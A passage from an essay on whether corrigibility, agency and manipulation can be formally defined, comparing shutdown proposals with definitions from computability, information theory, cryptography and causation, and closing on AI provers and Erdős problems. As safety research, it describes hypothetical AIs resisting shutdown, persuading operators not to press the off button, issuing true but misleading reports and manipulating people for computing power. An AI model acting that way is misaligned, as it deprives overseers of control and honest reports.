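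The agent from the first example then leaves the button alone, assuming that disabling it makes a press unlikely but not impossible. Disabling the button leaves the agent with 0 instead of 1 if the press comes and 9 instead of 10 if it doesn't, so the agent is worse off by 1 either way. For the same reason, it won't spend 0.1 on the loose wire. The test does better than utility indifference on the cranes, but it permits the agent to make them stoppable without requiring it to.

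The only fact about shutdown that this definition uses is when it happens, which a clock can measure, so a prover who knows nothing about people could work with it. But the rule only stops the agent from giving something up to influence the button. If the agent could talk its operators out of pressing the button at no loss to itself, doing so would not break the rule.

### Attempts that put people into it

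*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) treats the person as a source of information. A robot is unsure whether its planned action is good and believes that the person may know better. Suppose it gives the action an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 6 on average. If it lets the person decide, and they always decide correctly, it gets 10 four times in five and 0 otherwise, or 8 on average, so it has a reason not to disable its off switch.

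This depends on the person's judgement. If they decide correctly only 70% of the time, waiting is worth 5 and the robot does better by disabling the switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result weakens if the person is irrational or the robot is overconfident, and that a robot with another source of the same information may disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. So the designers have to tell the robot how reliable people are. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the robot can't infer this from behaviour without further assumptions about people.

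A robot that is unsure about its goal can still resist being turned off if it is sure about something else that is wrong. Soares and colleagues describe a system that aims to maximize people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

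Carey and Everitt put the person's interests directly into the definition. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. Let $H = 0$ mean that the user asks it to stop, let $S = 0$ mean that it and any sub-agents do stop, and let $U$ be how well things go for the user. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the user asks it to stop, it stops, so $P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$.
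- *Vigilance*: the chatbot ensures that the user asks it to stop whenever, given what the user knows, stopping would be better for them than continuing.
- *Caution*: stopping is acceptable on average, so $E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. This prevents the chatbot from making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a chatbot benefits its user on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, given what the user knows, the user asks the chatbot to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Either way, the user does at least as well as if the chatbot always stopped, and by caution, always stopping is worth at least 0.

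Suppose half of users gain 1 from chatting and half lose 1. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate anyone and stops on request is worth ½ on average. A second chatbot tricks every user into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. Every user gets the same result as with the first chatbot, but none has any control. The definition correctly rejects the second chatbot, which fails on obedience and vigilance.

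However, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the definition allows other kinds of manipulation. A shutdown instructable AI could influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, provided it does enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power. Carey and Everitt call vigilance and caution "value-laden" concepts. To check vigilance, we have to know what the user believes and what is good for them, and a human-blind prover would know neither. The prover could still prove the theorem, since $U$ can be any function.

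### A formula for power

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes giving an AI the overriding objective of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control it. Harms had earlier suggested a formula for this kind of power. Roughly, people's power is how much better things go, by their own standards, when their actions express their own values than when their actions express values picked at random.

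Suppose a person's taste is equally likely to be red or blue. The right colour scores 1, the wrong colour scores 0 and a ruined world scores −100. The formula uses two independently drawn tastes, one for scoring the result and one that the AI can detect in the person. Power is the average score when the person's action expresses the scoring taste, minus the average score when it expresses the detected taste.

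An AI that always provides the colour the person's action asks for gets 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so its score for power is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Now consider an AI that obeys when the action conflicts with the taste it detects, and ruins the world when they agree. In the first case they agree half the time, so its average is (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5. In the second they always agree, so its average is −100. This AI scores −49.5 − (−100) = 50.5, far more than the obedient one. Real people's actions usually match their tastes, so an AI maximizing this formula would ruin the world.

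Harms reported a version of this flaw the year after he published the formula, and recommended discarding the formula. He said that none of the other researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the flaw. Dropping the subtracted term is the obvious fix, but he worries that the AI would then gather power whenever its instructions were ambiguous.

If Harms had used a strong prover to find the policy that maximizes his formula, it could have returned the one that ruins the world, and any reader would have seen the problem. That would have saved a year, but it wouldn't have produced a better definition of power.

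### Five utilities in order of priority

Aran Nayebi goes furthest towards a complete construction, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He first proves an impossibility theorem. No single stream of reward can make an agent that maximizes it meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a broad class of environments, in which the agent can tamper with its reward and some disasters look mildly good to it. He therefore uses five separate utilities:

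- waiting for human approval,
- keeping the off switch usable,
- saying only true things,
- avoiding irreversible changes, and
- doing the task.

The agent maximizes their weighted sum, and the weights ensure that the task can never outweigh the safety terms. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the weights, in the order above, are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting for approval scores 1 and acting without it scores −1, so waiting adds 2 × 43 = 86 to the total. Truthfulness can change the total by at most 44, irreversibility by 21 and the task by 20, which add up to 85, so the agent waits. For longer interactions, Nayebi requires every sub-agent to inherit the same utilities. He also bounds the chance of failure when the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly.

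The definition of truthfulness avoids psychology by being narrow. Each message has a set of situations in which it is true, and the agent scores 1 if everything it says is true and −1 otherwise. Suppose a car's AI reports that nine of its ten safety tests went well, and doesn't mention that the tenth was for the brakes. Every sentence is true, so the AI scores 1, but the owner may well drive off without knowing about the brakes. Whether a sentence is true depends on the sentence and the world, but whether it misleads someone also depends on what they already believe and what they will infer.

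Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor good results guarantees the other. To show that his agent benefits people, he has to assume vigilance, meaning that a human overseer turns it off whenever the available information suggests they should. A true but misleading report would undermine this assumption. Carey and Everitt's definition instead makes the agent responsible for the person's vigilance.

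He regards the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, such as training accurate estimates of truthfulness and of impact on the world. For a language model, this would include checking its claims against retrieved documents. But somebody has to choose the training data, and much of what people mean by accepting correction would enter through that choice and not appear in the formulas. In the version with gradual loss of control, the designers also assign a risk to each action.

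It is also impossible to write a program that can always decide whether an arbitrary agent, perhaps one that an attacker has modified, will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could be built to do something catastrophic if and only if a given program eventually stops. A program that could always tell whether such agents are safe would solve Alan Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Knowing more about people would not change either result.

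### The objection from free will

The remaining step may be to define manipulation, but Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that there may be nothing to define. He works on designs for AI whose motives would loosely resemble people's social motives. He worries that an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect their norms might slowly shift those norms, without meaning to, until people accepted a future of drugged bliss. A robust definition of manipulation could rule this out, so he tried to find one.

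His explanation of the ordinary concept starts with how people think about wanting. When a friend reaches for a cup of coffee, we can't predict every movement of their hand, but we can predict that they will drink it. We explain this by saying that they want coffee, and we picture the wanting as something that starts inside them and has no earlier cause. If we learn of an earlier cause, such as a hormone that an empty stomach releases, it feels as if the hormone is partly in control.

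Manipulation is easy to define in this picture. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's free will, not Ahmed's. A person is empowered when their free will can bring about what they want. Corrigibility combines empowering the supervisor with not manipulating them, so more of what happens comes from the supervisor's free will and less from the AI's. An AI could avoid shutdown by breaking the button or by persuading its supervisor not to want to press it. We count both as failures because they make the outcome depend less on the supervisor's free will.

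But people's wants always have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and conversation, so tracing an action back to its origin doesn't lead to one person's free will. Byrnes adds that we tend to call an influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't. He thinks this whole way of thinking is partly specific to mainstream Western culture, though he doubts that the alternatives he knows of would help.

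One replacement he considers is Harms's stopgap, which compares what a person values with what they would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalizes any difference. This discourages harmless help that can change what people value, such as discussing the history of philosophy. Another is to compare the person with an idealized version of themselves who has had unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doesn't know how to train an AI to want something so abstract, and isn't sure that the reflection would have a definite result.

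Under Abram Demski's idea of "Vingean agency", an agent is something whose results we can predict better than its actions. By this test, a person whom an AI brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still count as an agent if they pursued paperclips with enough ingenuity. Limits on an AI's impact can't distinguish good advice from brainwashing either, since both can change a person's goals and so have a large effect. Byrnes also says that one way of measuring impact, attainable utility preservation, assumes that agents freely choose what to do. Nayebi's fourth utility extends this measure.

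The option Byrnes finds closest to the ordinary concept is an AI that gives people information without aiming at any particular effect on what they want. He rejects it because he wants AI to explain new and difficult ideas, particularly about AI safety. He doesn't think an AI can do this well unless it cares whether people understand, and changing what people believe tends to change what they want.

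An AI could also learn people's judgements about which interactions are good and bad. Byrnes regards this as giving up on a True Name and relying directly on human judgement. He doesn't think this approach reliably protects against the AI's other goals if the AI can gradually change that judgement.

He considers whether a mistaken concept could still be good enough, since people manage to be helpful while using it. He compares the concept to the illusion that the moon follows us at night. A NASA employee can have this illusion and still calculate lunar trajectories, but only because they don't use the illusion at work. An AI with an accurate model of people would similarly plan with that model, which doesn't include the concept of manipulation. He also observes that people who become skilled at influencing others mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership.

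Byrnes's current guess is that empowerment, corrigibility and manipulation have no True Names, or at least none that would be useful for making AI safe.

### Replies to the objection

The most interesting reply on whether a prover could find corrigibility came from a commenter whom others call John. He argues that general intelligence probably works by splitting problems into parts and giving each part to another copy of the same problem-solver. A copy could often do its own part better by taking over the copies working on other parts, but if copies regularly did this, the whole system would fail at anything complicated. Any powerful AI built this way must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating one another, and John guesses that different systems would converge on a natural solution. He admits that his argument doesn't identify that solution.

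Byrnes answers with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. They don't ruin it in a hot dryer, because the larger goal stays at the back of their mind while they dry the sweater. He thinks the brain works more like a person examining one part of a painting with the rest in view than like a set of separate modules. Similarly, an AI would keep its supervisor's wishes in mind as it worked, which he considers the obvious plan and not a new definition.

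John replied that people do lose sight of the larger goal quite often. Another commenter thought the argument works even for a mind that does one thing at a time. Someone who wants to remember to buy food will consider tying a string around a finger, but won't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. Something keeps people from exploiting their later selves when they plan, and it would be useful to know what.

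If John is right, a prover with no information about people might find a definition of corrigibility by studying how groups of problem-solvers can work together. But each problem-solver in such a group receives its goal from the one that created it, so there is a record of the original goal, and overwriting it is an exact event. People were never given a definite goal and are still working out what they want, which makes it difficult to distinguish advising them from manipulating them. John's definition could therefore work for the problem-solvers without specifying how an AI should treat its operators.

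Other commenters thought that Byrnes had given up too much. One said that control theory already describes a system as aiming at something when it pushes an error signal towards zero, which involves no uncaused wants. Another defined deception as communicating falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give a person incorrect beliefs, which the person then acts on in a way that serves the deceiver. This definition doesn't mention free will, and it would count the report about the car's brakes as deception. But it requires a model of what the person believes and what they would otherwise do, and it doesn't cover an AI that changes what someone wants by telling them only the truth.

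Harms replied that his stopgap concerns only what people want for its own sake. Under it, an AI is allowed to tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but not to tell them harrowing stories about pigs' suffering to change how much they care about pigs. The distinction is clear in these examples, but an AI would have to know which of a person's wishes are plans and which are ultimate values. Byrnes found this reasonable but too complicated to build into the kind of AI he studies.

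A commenter who defended Vingean agency proposed replacing "manipulation" with "illegitimate change of opinion". People usually trust their future opinions, but not changes that come from getting drunk or from taking a drug like heroin, which they know they would enjoy and want more of. Under this proposal, an AI should avoid influencing people in ways they would regard as illegitimate. The commenter expected what makes a change legitimate to be complex "in the same way that human value is complex". If so, a definition would need a lot of information about people.

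Another commenter thought people could get a good enough answer without a definition by telling an AI that follows instructions not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. Someone else objected that an AI with other goals could influence people so that they never ask the question that would expose it, or shape its behaviour so that the honest answer sounds harmless. This is Goodhart's law applied to a person's sense of being manipulated. The commenter who proposed the instruction thought an AI that really wanted to follow it would not look for such ways around it. That may be true, but it assumes the AI is already largely corrigible.

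### Which requirements need psychology

The table sorts the requirements that these attempts address by what a definition has to refer to.

| Requirement | What the definition refers to | State of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when somebody presses the button | a signal and a list of actions that count as stopping | exact once somebody writes the list |
| Don't pay to prevent or cause a press | costs and the probability of the signal | exact, in several versions |
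| Build only sub-agents that also stop | the sub-agents and the signal | exact |
| Keep the off switch usable | the state of the switch | exact |
| Say only true things | sentences and facts | exact for simple formal languages |
| Don't mislead | what the listener believes and will infer | stated informally |
| Ensure that people ask for shutdown when they should | what people know and what is good for them | exact once somebody supplies both |
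| Change what people want only in legitimate ways | which changes people would accept as legitimate | nobody has managed it |

The first five rows don't require any psychology. Someone still has to choose them and decide what counts as stopping, but a prover with no information about people could then look for agents that satisfy all five, or prove that none exist. An AI that met all five could still persuade its operators never to press the button by telling them only true things.

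## How other fields found their definitions

Agent foundations has few finished definitions, so it offers little evidence about how people arrive at good ones. Older fields offer more evidence. Specialists in computability, information and encryption largely agree on their basic definitions, while causation researchers have revised theirs for decades.

### A clerk with pencil and paper

David Hilbert asked for a general procedure that decides whether any given formula of a standard logical system is provable. If somebody had found one, other mathematicians could have recognised it as a procedure without defining the word. But to prove that none exists, somebody first had to say what all procedures have in common.

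Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined computability by analysing how a human clerk calculates. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper, and a single row of squares is enough. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because among infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart, and for similar reasons has only finitely many states of mind. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance; nobody sees immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. At each step, the clerk changes at most one symbol or looks at nearby squares, and may enter a new state of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the step. A machine with one internal setting for each state of mind can therefore carry out any calculation the clerk can.

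Turing conceded that all such arguments are "appeals to intuition" and rather unsatisfactory mathematically. He supported this one by proving that his machines can compute many familiar numbers, including π and e. He also proved that a sequence of 0s and 1s is computable exactly when some set of axioms settles every digit. An appendix outlines the proof that his definition is equivalent to Church's.

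Turing answered Hilbert in the same paper. For any machine, he could write a formula that is provable exactly when the machine eventually prints a 0. A general procedure for deciding provability would therefore determine whether a given machine ever prints a 0, and he had already shown that no machine can do this.

Church's definition came before Turing's and covers the same functions. Church and his student Stephen Kleene had proved that it included several large classes of functions from number theory, but Kurt Gödel still rejected it as an account of what people can calculate. Turing's paper convinced him. Since the two definitions are equivalent, no theorem about which functions are calculable could favour Turing's. His paper used facts about how a person calculates with a pencil to give a reason to believe that this was the class people had meant.

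The finished definition doesn't mention people, so this is choice dependence. A human-blind prover could have proved the equivalence, and might have come across the class of functions, since several formalisms lead to it. But it would have lacked Turing's argument that the class was the right one. That argument needs very little psychology, mainly that memory and eyesight are limited. Turing also gave a version without states of mind, in which the clerk stops after every step and leaves a written note on how to continue.

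The concept he was trying to define was also already fairly precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, "effective" is a technical term in logic and doesn't have its everyday meaning. Logicians already agreed on many examples of effective methods, whereas people who use the word "agent" disagree about whether ant colonies are agents.

### Information without meaning

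Engineers could already measure information when all the possible messages were equally likely. Ralph Hartley had proposed using the logarithm of the number of possible messages, so identifying one of eight messages takes three binary digits. Engineers had no measure for messages that were not equally likely, although telegraph codes saved time by using a single dot for E, the most common letter in English.

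In 1948, Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, began by discarding much of what people mean by "information". Messages usually have a meaning, but he considered this irrelevant to the engineer, who has to build a system that can send any message someone might choose. He then stated three requirements for a measure $H$ of how uncertain an outcome is:

- $H$ changes continuously with the probabilities.
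- When all outcomes are equally likely, $H$ increases with their number.
- If somebody splits a choice into stages, the uncertainty of each stage, weighted by the chance of reaching it, adds up to the original $H$.

He proved that only one formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit. Measured in bits, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has

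$$H = 0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits},$$

because its flips are much easier to guess.

Only the requirement about stages gives a reason to prefer entropy to some other measures, such as $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, the chance that two independent trials give different outcomes. This measure also changes continuously and increases with the number of equally likely outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Flipping a fair coin and then, half the time, making a further choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 gives the same probabilities. Entropy is 1.459 bits either way, but the other measure is 0.611 for the single choice and 0.722 for the two stages.

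Shannon wrote that this theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification of the definition lay in its implications. The most important implication is that if a source produces $H$ bits per symbol and a channel carries $C$ bits per second, some code can send symbols at any average rate below $C/H$ per second, and no code can exceed that rate.

The biased coin shows how this works. Sending 1,000 flips one at a time takes 1,000 binary digits. A sender could instead group the flips in pairs and use the code 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads, and 111 for two tails. The average length is then

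$$0.81 \times 1 + 0.09 \times 2 + 0.09 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 3 = 1.29$$

digits per pair, or 645 for 1,000 flips. The best code for groups of three needs about 533. Larger groups bring the number as close as anyone likes to 469, which is the entropy of 1,000 flips, and no code has a lower average.

Before anyone had defined entropy, people could have asked how many digits a message needs. If Shannon's formula had given the wrong number, engineers would have had reason to reject it, however attractive the three requirements were. The rival measure doesn't give the number of digits a message needs.

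Shannon's definition of information differs greatly from ordinary usage. He estimated that English is about 50% redundant, so a page of random letters carries roughly twice as much information as a page of English, although most readers would say it carries none. This did no harm, because engineers wanted to know how much a line had to carry. A prover that knew nothing about humans could have derived the formula from the three requirements, or from the question about codes alone, but people were needed to choose the question.

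### Encryption that leaks nothing

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published function, but only someone who knows a secret can easily reverse it. Early schemes were treated as secure if the function was hard to reverse. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) pointed out that a function can be hard to reverse in general but easy to reverse on messages with a special form, such as English sentences, and that an eavesdropper might work out part of a message without recovering all of it. They gave the example of a card game over the telephone, which is ruined if a player can learn even the colour of a hidden card. Richard Lipton had found that an existing scheme for such games leaked one bit about the cards.

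Encrypting with a fixed public function has an even simpler fault. If the message is one of 52 cards, an eavesdropper can encrypt all 52 and see which result matches. Even if a theorem correctly showed that the function is hard to reverse, the card would not be secret. Defining secrecy as difficulty of reversal is the same kind of mistake as choosing correlation instead of mutual information.

Goldwasser and Micali's conference paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, states informally that an adversary who sees the encrypted message can't obtain any information about the original. No public-key scheme can literally achieve this, because an adversary with unlimited time can try every possible message. The journal version requires that whatever someone can compute about the message in a reasonable time from its encrypted form, they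 could also have computed in a reasonable time without it. This property is now known as semantic security.

Anyone guessing the suit of a card from a shuffled deck will be right one time in four. Under semantic security, no efficient method does noticeably better after seeing the encrypted card, and the same holds for every other fact about the message. To achieve this, the sender uses randomness when encrypting, so each message has many possible encrypted forms.

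A second definition, indistinguishability, looks weaker. An adversary names two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, chosen at random, and must guess which one it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary guesses correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time.

To see why the definitions are equivalent, suppose somebody has a method that names the suit of an encrypted card correctly 40% of the time. They draw two cards at random from separate decks, submit both, and apply the method to the encrypted card they get back. If it names the second card's suit, they guess the second card, and otherwise they guess the first. When the encrypted card is the second, they are right 40% of the time. When it is the first, the method's answer has nothing to do with the second card and matches its suit only 25% of the time, so they are right 75% of the time. Overall they are right 57.5%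 of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so a scheme that leaks the suit also fails the indistinguishability test. Conversely, if someone can tell two encrypted messages apart, the scheme leaks which of the two was encrypted.

*The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) compares three very different formal definitions of security, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by Andrew Yao, and shows that they are equivalent. Such proofs are useful in practice because they let cryptographers establish semantic security, which is easier to recognise as secrecy, by proving indistinguishability, which is usually easier to prove.

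Even so, none of the three definitions covered attackers who alter encrypted messages, as Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme shows. In a toy version based on the number 21, the sender encrypts a "yes" vote as 1, 4 or 16, picked at random, and a "no" vote as 5, 17 or 20. For a number hundreds of digits long, Goldwasser and Micali assume that nobody can efficiently tell the two groups apart without knowing its prime factors. But anyone can multiply an encrypted vote by 5 and take the remainder after dividing by 21. This turns 4 into 20 and 20 into 16, and it reverses every other vote in the same way. An attacker could therefore change a vote without being able to read it. If the attacker then saw how the recipient counted the altered vote, they would know the original.

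Semantic security protects against someone who only listens. Cryptographers later strengthened the definition to cover an attacker who can submit encrypted messages and see how the recipient decrypts them. The original theorems were correct, and a prover could have discovered the trick of multiplying by 5. But somebody had to know what attackers do to realize that the definition should cover this kind of attacker.

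Proofs have also lagged behind definitions in encryption. Goldwasser and Micali could prove their scheme secure only by assuming that a certain problem in number theory is hard. A proof of security without any such assumption would show that P differs from NP, which researchers have been trying to prove since the 1970s.

### Who broke the bottle

Actual causation concerns particular events, such as whether faulty brakes caused an accident. Lawyers often ask whether the accident would have happened if the brakes had worked. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a familiar case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, yet people still say that her throw caused it to break.

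In 2001, Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that represents a story with variables and equations. In the bottle story, Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws it and hers doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Under Halpern's 2015 version, an event is a cause if changing it would prevent the outcome, possibly while some other variables are held at their actual values.

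| Change | Held at its real value | Suzy's rock | Billy's rock | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy doesn't throw | nothing | doesn't hit | hits | shatters |
| Suzy doesn't throw | Billy's rock doesn't hit | doesn't hit | doesn't hit | intact |
| Billy doesn't throw | anything | hits | doesn't hit | shatters |

Suzy's throw is therefore a cause and Billy's is not. This result depends on the model having variables for which rock hits the bottle. If the model included only the two throws and the bottle, the throws would have identical roles, and no definition could distinguish them.

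Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causation has gone through several revisions. In 2003, Hopkins and Pearl found a case where the original gave a doubtful answer, and Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005. Other researchers then found more counterexamples. Each counterexample combines a mathematical model with a human judgment about what caused what.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, explains an especially difficult group of counterexamples. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would start a fire. Now suppose a house stays dry if the river stays low or somebody has put out sandbags, and both are true. The two stories have the same equations and values, and only the names differ. Most people would call the match a cause of the fire, but few would say that the sandbags kept the house dry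 when the river never rose. A definition that uses only the equations and the values has to give the same verdict on both, so it gets one of them wrong. The argument from the two towns has the same structure.

Halpern's remedy adds information about what is normal. It draws on an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. If bad traffic makes someone ten minutes late, they blame the traffic, not leaving work at the usual time. The definition therefore considers only situations that are more normal than what really happened. A forest with neither lightning nor an arsonist is more normal, so the match counts as a cause. The sandbags don't count as a cause because a flood is less normal than a low river.

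The definition of causation uses normality because people's judgements about causes depend on it. If "normal" means frequent, a machine could measure it, for example by counting how often rivers flood. But if "normal" means what people expect of one another, as it might in a court case, the definition also refers to people. Causation is therefore the only one of the four concepts for which facts about people might enter the content of the definition as well as the choice of it. People also choose what the model includes. If they treat oxygen as part of the background, it can't be a cause of a forest fire, though Halpern notes that someone studying fires on Mount Everest might want to include it.

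Proofs have still been useful. Halpern proved that all three versions agree whenever the simple but-for test identifies a cause, and that anything the 2015 version counts as part of a cause is also a cause under the others. Under the original definition, a cause is always a single event. He and Pearl had published a claim that this was still true after their revision, and in 2008 he found that it was false. A strong prover might have caught the error at once. But no theorem has settled which version to adopt, and in 2015 Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. He thought the best anyone could do was show that a definition is useful.

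### Which of these agency resembles

| Concept | What was missing | Main reason to accept the definition | What proofs contributed | How people entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | what all procedures have in common | the analysis of a clerk | rival definitions coincide | choice |
| Information | a measure for unequal probabilities | it gives the shortest possible codes | only one formula fits; no code can do better | choice |
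| Secure encryption | protection against partial leaks | it rules out known leaks | rival definitions coincide; security under an assumption | choice |
| Actual causation | a test for cases like Suzy and Billy | it fits most judged examples | agreement on simple cases; a false claim corrected | choice, and perhaps content |

Altair hopes that agency will resemble computability. In a dialogue with Elizabeth on how fields acquire a shared framework, Alex expects this to happen when somebody publishes a framework and readers recognise that it captures what they meant, as they did with Turing and Shannon. But Alex also says that people can feel less confused even when their beliefs make no sense. Readers of Turing and Shannon had more than a feeling of recognition, because Turing's definition agreed with Church's and Shannon's gave a testable answer about code length.

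Definitions of agency don't yet have this kind of support. They conflict on whether a frozen chess network is an agent, and no theorem links them as Turing's appendix links his definition to Church's. This may be temporary, since Alex says some early definitions of an effective method were narrower than Turing's and so conflicted with it too. But definitions of agency also depend on which variables the researcher includes, as definitions of causation do, so on present evidence agency is closer to causation than to effective method.

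Goals resemble causation even more. The cake eater's behaviour can be interpreted in several ways, just as one set of equations fits both the fire and the dry house, and in both cases somebody has to add information. For causation, ranking situations by how normal they are resolves many of the hard cases. If a similarly small addition worked for goals, Armstrong and Mindermann's hope for a few simple assumptions would be justified. But Halpern found in 2015 that adding normality, or more variables, was not always satisfactory.

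Defining corrigibility is like defining encryption in some ways and causation in others. Keeping an off switch usable is a bit like keeping a message secret, because a good definition has to cover every trick an adversary might try. Goldwasser and Micali didn't have to list which facts people want to hide, since their definition covers all of them. The same approach would not work for manipulation, because operators need the AI to tell them things, whereas an eavesdropper is supposed to learn nothing. Somebody therefore has to separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

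That separation looks like a question about causation. In Byrnes's example, Bob lies to Ahmed about a button and Ahmed presses it. The press wouldn't have happened without the lie or without Ahmed's decision, so the but-for test counts both as causes. To hold Bob responsible, we could say Ahmed did what anyone would normally do with that information, while Bob's lie was abnormal. But in poker, bluffing is normal, and few people would say a player who bluffs well has wrongly taken control of the others. A definition along these lines would have to account for what people expect of one another in each setting.

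### Choosing cases that succeeded

Three of these four fields are famous because their definitions worked, as are the examples of Cantor and Maxwell, so they don't show how often the search for a definition succeeds. A fair estimate would also count the concepts that people tried to define and abandoned. The anonymous critic of Altair's post raised the same problem about elegant mathematics. Elizabeth partly avoids this bias by studying chaos theory, because researchers haven't finished connecting its examples, such as weather systems and a dripping faucet. She accepts the risk that "chaos" may not be a useful category.

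Actual causation is the clearest case here of a concept that still lacks an agreed definition despite plenty of mathematics. David Hume stated the but-for idea, that the effect would not have happened without the cause, in 1748. Researchers now have exact models, several competing definitions and theorems about how hard each is to compute, but they still argue about what counts as a cause in particular examples. More proofs alone would not end the argument, because those judgments are not theorems.

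Causation may have resisted definition partly because researchers have mostly tried to match people's judgements in every story anyone can invent. Other fields asked for less. Turing set out to capture a technical notion, Shannon ignored meaning, and Goldwasser and Micali defined secrecy against an eavesdropper instead of security in general. A court or an engineer with a specific purpose might manage with a simpler definition of causation that ignores some of the stories. Researchers could similarly narrow "agent" to what they need to predict whether a system will disable its off switch. Narrowing "manipulation" is riskier, because a narrow definition can leave out some kinds of harm. Semantic security covered only secrecy, so encrypted votes that nobody could read were still open to tampering.

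## What automated provers do with a flawed statement, and who can check it

In 2026, AI systems began to settle open questions that mathematicians cared about. Many were among the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed in the twentieth century, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on a website. For a test that the research organisation Epoch AI published in September, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August and whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that five AI models each had one attempt, with a budget of $300, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. Astra settled three more in further attempts, many with larger budgets, at a total cost of over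 $220,000. One of these three, a conjecture from 1931, turned out to be false.

By October 29, people and machines had settled 17 of the 68, many of them through a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others for problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations,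 which are listed in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Later in October, OpenAI claimed three more famous results. It has not made one of the proofs, which is 1,147 pages long, public while a committee of physicists examines it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of settling one conjecture in their test at roughly $10,000, which is modest for an important open problem. If that cost keeps falling, a mistake about what to prove will matter more than the cost of proving it. They stress that their test measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to identify the key lemmas than to prove them.

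### Correct proofs of the wrong claim

A prover works on the statement it receives. In 2026, AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 statements about Erdős problems that contributors had by then written for a public library of Lean statements, which Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the library's paper, credits the system with resolving nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count nine statements covering seven problems, and say that the proofs unambiguously settled only four of the problems. The system settled two of the three parts of a fifth problem, and only a variant of a sixth. The answer to the seventh, problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density".

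The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the fraction of all whole numbers that belong to it. The even numbers, for example, have density 1/2. But numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 1/9 of the numbers up to 999 and about 5/9 of the numbers up to 1,999, and the fraction keeps swinging between these values as the range grows. This set therefore has no exact density, but it has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim in problem 741 for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open. Both of its answers are correct, but a proof can't settle which kind of density Erdős meant.

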